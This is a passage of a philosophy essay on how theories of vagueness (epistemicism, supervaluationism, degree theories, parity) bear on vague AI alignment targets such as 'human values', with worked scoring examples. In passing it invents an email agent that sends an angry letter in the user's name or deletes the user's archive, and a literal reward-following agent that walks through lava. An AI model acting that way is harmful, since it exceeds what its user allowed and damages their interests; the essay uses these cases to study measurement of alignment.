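Epistemicists can resist the last step. If permissibility matters little near the boundary, as Dougherty suggests it may, Mia should react almost identically in both cases. Hawthorne (2022) defends epistemicism more generally in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, arguing that several recent objections to it fail. The dilemma also has little force against someone who takes "human values" to mean facts about what people want, since Constantinescu allows that naturalists can accept vague moral properties.

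Alternatively, words such as "permissible" might be vague only because people never settled exactly what they mean. Dougherty doubts that this captures the whole problem. If you can't decide whether to call a reddish-orange patch red, you have nothing further to worry about once you learn that the conventions for "red" leave the case open. But if you are wondering whether you may destroy a nineteen-week embryo, learning the same about "permissible" won't end your worry, because you still have to decide what to do.

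Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, places the vagueness in the world itself. One of her examples is a series of cases in which amputating someone's arm would save lives, with a few more lives at stake in each case than in the last. Some of these amputations seem to be borderline cases of permissible action. She argues that if moral realism is true, no account that places this vagueness in language can explain it, whether the account is "shifty" (slightly different use would change what "permissible" refers to) or "rigid" (it wouldn't).

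*Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) replies that Schoenfield's case against shifty accounts assumes that enough data about language would resolve every moral indeterminacy. It also argues that her case against rigid accounts assumes the disputed claim that moral vagueness would persist even in a perfect language. If Schoenfield is right, even a judge who knew everything and spoke such a language couldn't identify the first miss, because there wouldn't be one. The cases at the ends of the series would still be clear, so amputating an arm to save a million lives, for example, is permissible if any amputation is.

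### Borderline cases and ordinary moral uncertainty

If epistemicism is true, a practical person could treat "Is F620 a miss?" almost like any other hard moral question, assigning a probability to each answer, looking for more evidence and hedging in the meantime. There is an answer, and it makes sense to be, say, 60 per cent confident that F620 is a miss and 40 per cent confident that it isn't. It would be a mistake, though, to expect the evidence to settle the question. Preference learning, which Dobbe and colleagues pair with epistemicism, could in principle reduce the judge's uncertainty about what people want, but no amount of it would remove the margin for error.

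If there is no fact about F620, the probabilities are misleading. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr 2003) compares two questions that most people would decline to answer: whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. People decline the second question because they don't know the answer, but they decline the first for a different reason.

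Field shows how degrees of belief could reflect this difference. Suppose the judge is 10 per cent confident that F620 is determinately a miss, 10 per cent confident that it is determinately not a miss, and 80 per cent confident that it is neither. On Field's model, her degree of belief that F620 is a miss is 0.1, and so is her degree of belief that it isn't. These add up to 0.2, whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to 1. The missing 0.8 is her confidence that the question has no settled answer. She still fully believes that F620 either is a miss or isn't, so the model changes the laws of probability but keeps classical logic.

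The difference matters to anyone reading an audit. Suppose an auditor labels two AI systems "50 per cent likely to be misaligned". One is A620, whose behaviour the auditor knows exactly. The other has aims nobody has established and might turn out to be A0 or A1000. The label suits the second system, which the auditor should test further before anyone uses it. For A620 the label is misleading, because there is no hidden danger and further tests would reveal nothing new. Someone still has to decide whether to accept A620 as it is. It is a further problem what to do when a duty is itself indeterminate.

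People can also give up on a question too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though the question sounds unanswerable. Some disputes about what an AI system should do may also have answers, and an auditor who declares those disputes borderline will stop looking for them.

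## The view that a clear miss is a miss on every reasonable sharpening

Supervaluationists, like epistemicists, keep classical logic and accept that some future in the row is the first miss. But epistemicists think there is a hidden fact about which future it is, whereas supervaluationists think people's use of "human values" settles that there is a first miss without settling which one.

### Ways of making a word exact

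Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) is the classic statement of this view. Fine treats vagueness as a shortage of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. Suppose the only rules for "nice" are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open, and no further fact about 14 would settle whether it is nice. Speakers could extend the rules to count 14 as nice or as not nice without taking back anything they had already said. Deciding that 20 isn't nice, however, would change the word's meaning rather than complete it.

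A sharpening completes a vague word's rules so that they settle every case. An admissible sharpening must keep the clear cases and respect what Fine calls penumbral connections, which are logical links that hold even among borderline cases. Some link cases of a single word. For example, if Herbert, who is borderline bald, counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs. Others link different words, so a blob on the border between pink and red can count as pink or red, but not both.

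Fine uses a blob on the border between pink and red to argue against theories that give borderline sentences a third truth value, or a degree of truth, and work out the value of a longer sentence from the values of its parts. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is also indefinite, since it only repeats itself, but "the blob is pink and the blob is red" is false. Both longer sentences join two indefinite sentences with "and", so no rule based only on the values of the parts can give the right value for both.

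Fine's alternative is to consider all the admissible sharpenings together. A sentence is true if it is true on every one of them, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "The blob is pink and red" is false, and "the blob is pink or red" is true, although neither "the blob is pink" nor "the blob is red" is true. Fine sees this as a rule against pedantry, because if a sentence is true whichever exact meaning we give its words, we don't have to choose a meaning before calling it true.

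On this view, an outcome is a clear miss if it fails the value target on every reasonable sharpening of "human values", and borderline if it meets the target on some sharpenings and fails it on others.

### Three values and a pass mark

For example, suppose an outcome gets a mark from 0 to 100 on each of three values: welfare, autonomy and absence of suffering. Its score is a weighted average of the marks, and a score of 50 or more is a hit. Everyone accepts that all three values matter and that none dominates, but the phrase "human values" doesn't fix the exact weights. A set of weights is admissible if each weight is between 0.2 and 0.4 and they add up to 1. Each admissible set is one sharpening.

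There are infinitely many such sets, but only three need checking. Each outcome's score is a linear function of the weights, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners of the admissible region. Each of the three corners gives one value a weight of 0.2 and the other two a weight of 0.4.

| Outcome (welfare, autonomy, absence of suffering) | Score if welfare weighs 0.2 | Score if autonomy weighs 0.2 | Score if absence of suffering weighs 0.2 | Status |
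|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 75, 70) | 74 | 75 | 76 | Clear hit |
| (90, 20, 50) | 46 | 60 | 54 | Borderline |
| Extinction: (0, 0, 100) | 40 | 40 | 20 | Clear miss |

Extinction gets the full score for absence of suffering, since nobody is left to suffer, but it still falls ten points short of a hit on the reasonable weightings that favour it most. A weighting that gave absence of suffering half the total weight would score extinction at 50, which is a hit, so the result depends on having good reason to exclude that weighting.

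Penumbral connections appear in the example too. The outcomes (90, 20, 50) and (20, 90, 50), which swap the marks for welfare and autonomy, are both borderline. But their scores add up to at least 106 on any admissible weighting, so they can't both be below 50. "At least one of these outcomes is a hit" is therefore true, although neither is a clear hit. (90, 25, 50) is also borderline, but it is better than (90, 20, 50) in one respect and worse in none, so if (90, 20, 50) is a hit, (90, 25, 50) is too. A developer who has to classify these last two outcomes may pass both, fail both, or pass only the better one, but passing only the worse one would be a mistake on every admissible weighting.

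Fine argues that people can understand a word through infinitely many sharpenings that nobody has listed. They grasp the sharpenings all together through a general condition, just as they can understand what a precise shade is without being able to specify one. "Each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4" is one such condition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many complete sharpenings of a whole language would be too complicated for anyone to remember, so nobody could actually adopt them.

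### The first miss that nobody can name

Now take a row of outcomes in which welfare stays at 60, absence of suffering stays at 50, and autonomy falls from 100 to 0 one point at a time. The last hit comes at a different place on each of the three corner weightings:

- If welfare weighs 0.2, the last hit has an autonomy mark of 45.
- If absence of suffering weighs 0.2, the last hit has an autonomy mark of 40.
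- If autonomy weighs 0.2, the last hit has an autonomy mark of 30.

"Some one-point loss of autonomy turns a hit into a miss" is true on every admissible weighting, so a supervaluationist calls it true. "The loss from 40 to 39 turns a hit into a miss" is true on some weightings and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. Tolerance, the claim that no one-point loss turns a hit into a miss, is false on every weighting because each has a cutoff. The same reasoning applies to the futures from F0 to F1000, and it blocks the sorites without positing a hidden boundary.

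Fine suggests two reasons why tolerance seems true anyway. The first is that any number that refutes it looks arbitrary. This arbitrariness has nothing to do with vagueness, since the number of straws that breaks a camel's back looks arbitrary too. The second is that the refuting number changes from one sharpening to the next, so nobody can point to it.

Critics find the result hard to accept because normally, if there is a first miss, some particular future is the first miss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the complaint, supervaluationists assert that a sharp step exists and then add that they don't mean there is really a sharp threshold. Fine defends a similar claim about "either it is bald or it isn't" by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. If John went to a river bank and not to a bank that holds money, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever bank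 the speaker means, but neither half is true on both meanings. Michael Tye objects that logic applies to sentences only after someone has settled what they mean, so a sentence that would be true however one settled its meaning isn't yet true.

This objection is strongest against claims about where the line falls. If Tye is right, "There is a first miss" is true only in an unusual sense. "F1000 is a miss" is a simpler claim, and even on Tye's view it would be true once someone settled the meaning, whichever admissible way they chose.

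Williamson's argument that a borderline sentence can't lack a truth value relied on the principle that "F620 is a miss" is true if and only if F620 is a miss. Supervaluationists who equate truth with truth on every sharpening have to give up this principle. They accept that F620 either is a miss or isn't, so the principle would make either "F620 is a miss" or "F620 is not a miss" true, and F620 would not be borderline.

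They also lose some familiar rules of inference once the language contains a word such as "clearly". If "F620 is a miss" is true on every sharpening, then F620 is clearly a miss, so the first claim entails the second. Contraposition, which reverses an entailment and negates both claims, would then let us infer "F620 is not a miss" from "F620 is not clearly a miss". But if F620 is borderline, the premise is true and the conclusion isn't. This loss is less serious than it sounds, because an auditor shouldn't conclude that an outcome isn't a miss just because it isn't a clear one.

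Subvaluationists use the same sharpenings but count a sentence as true if it is true on at least one and false if it is false on at least one. They therefore count "F620 is a miss" as both true and false, whereas supervaluationists count it as neither. The two theories agree at the ends of the row. F1000 fails on every sharpening, so on both theories it is a miss and not a hit.

In 2020 Fine conceded that his earlier theory had not reconciled particular borderline cases with the law of excluded middle, and he blamed the idea that a particular case can be borderline in its own right. On his new account, someone who judges a row of cases one by one must suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no specific case at which she must do so. Williamson objects that the new logic rules out more harmless inferences than even intuitionism, a well-known rival to classical logic.

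Fine's 1975 theory also assumes that vagueness is in words. He accepted at the time that excluded middle should fail for a precise description of something that is itself vague, such as the stars a person "sees" after pressing on her eyes. If Schoenfield is right that moral vagueness is in the world, the theory fits "permissible" less well than it fits "bald".

### What to do when a duty is indeterminate

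Supervaluationism explains what it is for F620 to be borderline, but it doesn't settle whether we should accept an AI system that would bring F620 about. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, introduces this kind of problem with an example. Fred has much better policies than Mary, but you may have promised Mary your vote at a party. You remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous, and you were a borderline case of being too drunk to make a promise. If you promised, you ought to vote for Mary, but the facts don't settle whether you promised.

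Williams separates what you objectively ought to do, given all the facts, from the "decision ought", which is advice that someone in your position can use. He asks what that advice should be when the objective ought is indeterminate. The indeterminacy can come from comparing values as well as from a word like "promise". In another of his cases, you can take a bag of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity. You know how much good each would do, but there may be no exact rate at which help for the arts makes up for a night on the street. The three-value example is indeterminate in the same way because its weights are missing.

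He compares three families of answer and picks the best version of each, without recommending one overall.

The first family treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, which would be convenient because theories of how to act under uncertainty already exist. Suppose a borderline outcome is worth 1 if it meets some condition and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who is 50% confident that it meets the condition gives it an expected value of 0.5, and so prefers an option worth 0.8. But this calculation works only if she is uncertain about a fact. If she is uncertain about what morality values, Williams would leave that uncertainty out, so the outcome is worth either 1 or 0 and she can't know which.

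The charity case causes another difficulty, because if the two charities had exactly equal expected value, an extra penny for one of them should settle the matter, but people stay as torn as before. Epistemicism, the obvious theory to support this family, has a special problem with moral words. Williamson explains our ignorance of a boundary by saying that slightly different usage would have moved it. The boundary of "permissible" doesn't seem to depend on usage in that way. If travellers met a community that used the word by quite different standards, they would think they disagreed with its members about what is permissible, not that the two groups were discussing different things. Williams therefore prefers a theory he developed with Elizabeth Barnes, on which indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world. Barnes and Ross Cameron combine it with ordinary uncertainty about the indeterminate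 matters.

The second family revises classical logic or the classical account of truth. Williams illustrates it with a bower bird, which values outcomes by how many blue things they contain. The bird can peck right and create one blue object, or peck left and create two borderline blue ones. If it counts only the things of which it is *true* that they are blue, its choice depends on the theory of vagueness:

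| Theory of borderline sentences | Value added by pecking left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | Right |
| Both true and false | 2 | Left |
| True to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | Left |
| True to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | Right |

Each theory gives a definite answer, although whether the objects are blue is still indeterminate. It is hard to find a similar rule that removes the indeterminacy in cases like the two charities. Williams then tests what the theories imply when the duty itself is indeterminate. You have promised to bring the bird something blue, and you can bring a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon. Theories on which borderline sentences are neither true nor false, or both, have trouble explaining why, because their best accounts of what you ought to decide permit either choice. A degree theorist can say that you should choose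 the option that is permissible to the highest degree, so Williams rates this the best of the family. He admits that the matching rule for ordinary uncertainty goes wrong. A doctor may have one drug that is certain to help a little and two others, one that cures and one that kills, which she can't tell apart. She should choose the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best.

Williams's own view belongs to the third family, which uses sharpenings. He keeps classical logic and defines truth as truth on the one correct sharpening, but says that it is indeterminate which sharpening is correct. An option is permissible, in the sense that guides decisions, if it is not determinately wrong, so you may vote for Mary or for Fred. But you have to make up your mind in a stronger sense than someone who picks one of two identical tins of soup, because voting for Mary commits you to treating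 similar words as a promise on later occasions, and voting for Fred commits you to not treating them as one.

The commitment matters because switching weightings can leave an agent worse off on every value. In the three-value example, suppose an agent has the outcome (90, 20, 50). Using the weighting that gives welfare 0.2, it swaps this for (20, 90, 50), and the score rises from 46 to 60. It then adopts the weighting that gives autonomy 0.2, on which its new outcome scores 46, and swaps again for (89, 19, 49), which scores 59. Each swap replaced a miss with a hit on the weighting in use at the time, but the agent now has one point less on every value than it started with.

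The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that irrelevant factors, such as what a judge had for lunch, can affect officials' verdicts in borderline cases, and that a lottery would remove this bias. But a new draw for every case would bring back the inconsistency that Williams wants people to avoid.

He allows either choice because anyone who criticises you for voting for Mary must claim that you hadn't promised, which takes a side on a question with no settled answer. A critic who stays neutral on that question has no grounds for complaint. The same applies to an operator who accepts or rejects A620, the system that brings about F620, as long as they treat similar systems alike. But a critic can condemn an operator for accepting A1000 without taking a side on any borderline case.

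Williams doesn't think people should be comfortable with such choices. You reached your view about the promise by a process that could as easily have led you to the opposite one, and acting on unreliable processes is a fault in a person even when the act turns out well. In the bower bird case, you may strictly bring either the spoon or the fork, but a good person brings the spoon, because only bringing the spoon reliably keeps the promise. If the choice is between the fork and a red knife, she brings the fork, with some unease. Likewise, an agent should choose the clear hit (80, 75, 70) over the borderline outcome (90, 20, 50), and the borderline outcome over extinction.

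### An agent that doubts its reward function

Some proposals for AI have a similar structure. A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, so the agent in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations. Many other reward functions would fit that evidence equally well and differ only in situations the designer never considered. The agent keeps all of these as candidates and plans cautiously, judging each plan by its worst result under any of them.

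Researchers tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, a designer wanted a robot to reach a goal and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contained no lava, so the reward function was not designed to handle it. When lava appeared on a new map, an agent that took the reward function literally went straight through it. The cautious agent tended to go around, because some of the candidate reward functions penalized lava heavily.

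Each candidate works rather like a sharpening, with two differences. The agent assumes, as an epistemicist would, that one candidate is correct and it doesn't know which. More information from the designer could also narrow down the candidates, but if there is no fact about how to weigh welfare against autonomy, no information would make one weighting the right one.

The other difference is that planning for the worst case can conflict with the rule of never choosing a clear miss if you can avoid it. In the three-value example, an outcome with 47 on every value scores 47 on every weighting, so it is a clear miss. The outcome (90, 20, 50) is borderline, but its worst score is 46, so an agent that compares worst scores will choose the clear miss instead. Williams's good person would choose the borderline outcome. Judging by the worst case is still sensible when some candidates are disastrous,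 as with the lava.

### Acting where extrapolated wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a target for a superintelligent AI system that uses many people's wishes in place of many weightings. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his "volition" is for B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Under the proposal, the AI system should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and it should act where those wishes cohere.

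Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when extrapolating a person's wishes. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a person might end up wanting either of two things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the system must not guess. It should leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

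Spread is the closest match to Fine's theory, which holds that the ways a word could become more precise are already part of its meaning. Similarly, a person's present wishes may allow several extrapolations without favouring any of them. Some questions still get the same answer on every extrapolation. For example, Yudkowsky is confident that Fred wouldn't want an AI system to cover the solar system with paperclips, even if Fred has never heard of a paperclip.

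Agreement between people is a looser standard than truth on every sharpening. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people without strong disagreement from others. It requires neither unanimity nor a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Steering humanity into one narrow future also requires more agreement than keeping it out of one. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, an AI following this standard shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

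In the same essay, Yudkowsky demotes these rules to optional features of a good future. He worries that a system that demanded so much agreement might be unable to replace its programmers' first design with a better one.

A supervaluationist would also worry that extrapolating people's wishes can overturn clear cases, which an admissible sharpening must preserve. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He wants the system to allow for such moral progress, and he says that something about the future it leads to will horrify people today. So an outcome that everyone now regards as a clear miss could become a hit once the system has extrapolated their wishes. Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look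 at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would have to distinguish a future that is merely shocking from one that is really a miss.

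## The views that replace a yes-or-no target with comparisons

Epistemicists and supervaluationists both ask whether an outcome is a miss, and they expect a yes or a no wherever there is an answer. But an outcome can also fail people's values a little or a lot, and it can be worse than another outcome even when nobody can say whether either is a miss. Degree theorists therefore let "F500 is a miss" be partly true. Philosophers of hard choices study how two outcomes compare when each is better in some respect.

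### Sentences that are partly true

On a degree theory, truth runs from 0 for a completely false sentence to 1 for a completely true one. "F0 is a hit" has degree 1, "F1000 is a hit" has degree 0, and "F500 is a hit" might be about half true. Nicholas Smith argues in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) that this keeps what was right in tolerance, the principle that two very similar cases must get the same verdict. Applied a thousand times in a row, tolerance would give F0 and F1000 the same verdict. Smith requires only closeness, which says that if two cases are very similar in the respects that matter for a word, applying the word to one is very nearly as true as applying it to the other. Small drops in truth can then add up to the difference between F0 and F1000. A sharp boundary violates closeness, because one small loss would take "is a hit" from completely true to completely false.

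In *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997), Dorothy Edgington gives degrees the structure of probabilities. She calls a sentence's degree its verity, and the amount by which it falls short of 1 its unverity. In a valid argument, the conclusion's unverity can't exceed the sum of the premises' unverities. Similarly, someone who is 1 per cent doubtful about each of two premises may be up to 2 per cent doubtful about what follows from them.

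Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that the verity of "is a hit" drops by 0.001 at each step from F0 to F1000. The sorites then goes like this:

1. "F0 is a hit" has verity 1.
2. "F412 is a hit" has verity 0.588 and "F413 is a hit" has verity 0.587. The claim that the step between them turns a hit into a miss has verity 0.001, which is the difference, so its denial has verity 0.999. The same goes for every other step.
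3. The argument needs 1,000 of these denials. Each falls short of complete truth by 0.001, so together they fall short by 1.
4. The conclusion, "F1000 is a hit", may therefore fall short by 1, which makes it completely false.

Every premise is almost true and every inference is valid, but the conclusion becomes less true with each step. If the argument stopped at F10, its conclusion would still be 0.99 true, and at F100 it would be 0.9 true. A lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner works similarly. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but one is certain to win.

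Edgington's rules also make "some step turns a hit into a miss" completely true, because the thousand verities of 0.001 add up to 1. Supervaluationists reach the same odd result. Other degree theorists avoid it by calculating a compound sentence's degree of truth from the degrees of its parts, commonly giving "P and Q" the lower of the two. On that rule, "some step turns a hit into a miss" is only half true. But so is "no step turns a hit into a miss", even though it implies that F1000 is a hit if F0 is.

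The rule also goes wrong in simpler cases. One ball is clearly red and halfway to being small, and another is halfway to being red and halfway to being small. The first is the better example of a small red ball, but the rule gives both 0.5. Edgington instead multiplies the verity of "it is red" by the verity that "it is small" would have if one decided to count the ball as red. If size and colour are independent, the first ball gets 0.5 and the second 0.25.

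Critics such as Rosanna Keefe object that degrees are falsely precise. If it is hard to believe that people's use of "human values" puts the boundary at F612, it is no easier to believe that it makes "F412 is a hit" true to degree 0.588 and not 0.59. Edgington treats the numbers as an idealisation, and Smith allows many acceptable assignments of degrees, no one of them better than the rest. This brings Smith's theory closer to supervaluationism, which also uses a set of acceptable models. The diagnosis of the sorites works even without exact numbers, because it needs only that each premise falls slightly short of the truth and that a thousand slight shortfalls can add up to a large one.

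### Distance from a model case

Peterson and Gärdenfors apply a similar idea to AI in *How to Measure Value Alignment in AI* (2023). They use Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which represents a concept as a region on a map, where the distance between two items shows how unlike they are. For a value such as fairness, the items are cases, and the region forms around those that people treat as clear examples. They measure an AI system's alignment by how close its decisions are to that region, so one system can be better aligned than another even if nobody has drawn a line between "aligned" and "misaligned".

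An invented example shows how borderline regions arise. An AI agent manages someone's email, and the map is a single line:

- At 0 is a model of good conduct, in which the agent drafts a reply and waits for approval.
- At 8 is a model of bad conduct, in which it sends an angry letter in the user's name.
- At 10 is another model of bad conduct, in which it deletes the user's archive to save space.

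A case belongs with whichever model is nearer. The halfway point between the good model and the angry letter is 4, and between the good model and the deleted archive it is 5. A case at 4.5 counts as bad if the angry letter is the standard of bad conduct and as good if the deleted archive is. If both are fair examples, everything between 4 and 5 is borderline. A case at 6 is clearly bad by either standard, and a case at 9 is worse.

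With more than one dimension, the order of cases can depend on how the axes are scaled. Suppose the map has one axis for harm to the user's finances and another for harm to her privacy, with the good model at zero on both. A case with 6 units of financial harm is farther from the model than one with 5 units of privacy harm. If privacy counts one and a half times as much, the second case moves to 7.5 and becomes the farther one. Geometry cannot determine how much privacy should count. But a case with both 6 units of financial harm and 5 of privacy harm is farther away than either of the others on any scale.

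Distance also has no direction. An agent that behaved much better than the model case would be far from it too, so anyone using the measure has to know whether a case is better or worse than the model.

### What comparisons settle

Each future in the row from F0 to F1000 contains all the losses of the one before. F620 is therefore worse than F600, although nobody can say whether either is a miss. The philosopher Ruth Chang similarly points out in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that "long" is vague but "longer than" needn't be. A developer choosing between an AI system that would bring about F600 and one that would bring about F620 doesn't need to know where the misses begin.

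How bad an outcome is differs from how true it is to call it a miss. F990 and F1000 are both misses to degree 1, or very nearly, but F1000 is worse. An AI system that aimed only to make "this is a miss" less true would have almost no reason to prefer F990.

Comparisons can't replace the target altogether. If the only two systems on offer would bring about F900 and F950, the first is better, but F900 is still a miss. Someone has to be able to say that neither is acceptable. Comparisons also become harder once outcomes differ in kind. They were easier in the row because it was built so that each future was worse than the last in some respect and better in none.

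### The small-improvement argument

Most people assume that if two things can be compared at all, one is better or they are equally good. The small-improvement argument challenges this. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, credit versions of it to Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Chang, and trace related arguments about preferences back to the 1950s. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet for their taste alone, after trying both:

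1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the pie without it.
3. The pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the plain pie would also be better than the sorbet. By lines 2 and 3, that isn't so.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse, and not equally good.

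Tasting both desserts is meant to rule out ignorance as the explanation. Raz concludes that such items are incomparable. Chang concludes that they are on a par, which she regards as a fourth relation alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good". Two careers on a par are comparable and similar in value, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

John Broome thinks the comparison is vague. On his reading, lines 1 and 3 claim too much, because it is indeterminate, rather than false, that the pie is better than the sorbet. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, shows how indeterminacy produces the same pattern in his example of a choice between an arts charity and a homeless charity. Suppose a donation would do 20 units of good for the arts or 25 for homeless people. The correct weight for the arts lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to homelessness,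 and nothing determines exactly where.

| Option | Score if the arts weigh 0.4 | Score if the arts weigh 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arts charity | 8 | 12 |
| Arts charity with a small bonus | 9 | 13 |
| Homeless charity | 15 | 10 |

The homeless charity wins on the first weighting and the arts charity on the second, so neither is determinately better. Giving the arts charity a one-point bonus changes neither result. It would need a bonus of more than seven points to win on both weightings. The case can be described without adding a fourth relation to better, worse and equally good.

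### Broome's case for vagueness

Broome defends his reading in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces in Britain and staying in France to care for his mother. Broome holds the option of staying fixed and varies the journey. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is easy and the student would contribute a lot, while staying is definitely better if the journey is dangerous and likely to fail. For some journeys in between, neither is definitely better. Everyone should expect some vagueness there, because "better" is a vague word. The dispute is about whether there is also a range of journeys for which it is definitely false that leaving is better, definitely false that staying is better, and definitely false that they are equal. Chang's account requires such a range.

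Broome's original argument against it was the "collapsing principle". Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, retells his supporting example. Canberra names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who doesn't have one yet. Suppose that, of two candidates, it is false that Wye is greater, but indeterminate, and so not false, that Exe is greater. The suburb should obviously go to Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must be greater. Now suppose there were a stretch of parity with blurred edges. For a journey on the upper edge, it would be false that staying is better but not false that leaving is better. By the principle, leaving would then be better, so the journey wouldn't be on an edge. A stretch of parity would therefore need sharp edges, which are hard to believe in.

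Luke Elson has since found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care how big they are. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is borderline. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle isn't universally true, though he thinks it may hold in common cases.

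Broome relies more on a second consideration. As the journeys improve, leaving seems to come steadily closer to being better than staying. Vagueness can explain this, because the better the journey, the more sharpenings there are on which leaving is better. If leaving and staying were instead on a par over some range of journeys, this progress would apparently stop within that range. Broome admits that this argument is also inconclusive, since something else might provide the gradation that parity lacks.

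### Chang's two objections

Chang's first objection is about settling a case by fiat. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, one can close the question by stipulating that he is. But stipulating that a career in banking is better than one in interior design leaves open how the careers compare. She calls this a "resolutional remainder" and insists that it is a fact about the case, whether or not anyone feels uneasy. A teacher who declares Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's, because she has to declare something, hasn't settled which is more beautiful, even though little depends on it.

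Constantinescu and Williams both reply that the stakes explain the difference. Constantinescu imagines that someone must sort people into bald and not bald for a boss who plans to kill the bald ones. Tossing a coin over a borderline case would be monstrous, and two sorters who disagreed would have something serious to argue about, but "bald" would be as vague as before. He also mentions a 1991 court case in which the British tax authorities, who charged VAT on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on cakes, argued that Jaffa Cakes were biscuits. The money at stake made the question feel substantive without making it less vague.

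Williams uses stranger cases, in which no values conflict. In one, Alpha will enter a cabinet that scrambles her mind and body so thoroughly that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a holiday now if Omega does forced labour later. The bargain is fair if Alpha is Omega and repugnant if she isn't. Learning that there is no fact of the matter wouldn't make Alpha comfortable. Williams attributes Alpha's "angst" to having to make up her mind in an unreliable way, which will keep tempting her to reopen the question.

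Chang uses the finger paintings to argue that a remainder exists even when little is at stake, but the example is less decisive than she suggests. A coin can settle which child gets the ribbon but not which painting is more beautiful. Similarly, stipulation can settle which list Statham's name goes on, but it is debatable whether it settles anything else about his baldness. Dougherty points out that learning that "permissible" is vague doesn't reduce the worry about the embryo, which also suggests that vagueness can leave a remainder in moral cases.

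Her second objection concerns sequences of choices. Suppose you choose design over banking, and then someone offers you the same banking job without its year-end bonus. That choice is hard too, and you take the job. You now have a worse job than the banking job you turned down. Chang calls this "normative leakage". Vagueness theorists must say that you went wrong somewhere, because no single sharpening can rank design above banking, banking above banking without the bonus, and banking without the bonus above design. Chang thinks that you may have made no mistake. She imagines an Easy World in which there is always a best career, a best city and a best spouse, or an exact tie. People there would only ever discover what they ought to do. She argues that hard choices let people commit themselves to an option and so create a new reason in its favour, and let them change direction later even if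 they lose something by it.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Chang agrees that a commitment can bind. If you committed yourself to the independence of a designer's life, design may now be better for you than either banking job, and you should turn down the second offer. Williams quotes an earlier paper in which Chang wrote that the permission to choose either of two options on a par "must be constrained by one's other choices". The two sides do disagree about someone who switches without having been bound. Vagueness theorists say this person has made an error, and Chang doesn't.

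The stricter rule looks safer for AI agents, whoever is right. In the three-value example, an agent that switched weightings between swaps ended up a point worse off on every value. A person who does this with her own career may be remaking her life, but that doesn't excuse an AI agent that does it with a client's savings. The excuse is weakest on Chang's view, because she holds that machines can't make commitments of this kind.

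### Systems that recognise hard choices

In 2021, Goodman used Chang's theory to argue that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces the success of a result to a single number. Given two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal, so a system that ranks options by such a number cannot represent parity. One of Goodman's examples was the choice between rival definitions of fairness. He thinks that some of these are on a par and that only people can commit to one, which engineers can then build into a system.

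Chang proposes designing AI systems to identify when options are on a par and prompt a person for input. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to develop such a model, which she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes. Their team includes the supervaluationist Kit Fine. In recruitment, for example, a system could rank most candidates by the employer's criteria and flag pairs who are strong in different ways. The hiring committee would then decide which values matter most for the post, and its decision would shape both the outcome and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also prototyping an app that would use a language model to take people through the values at stake in their own hard choices. The project uses simplified "toy" models, so it can't yet show that the approach works at scale.

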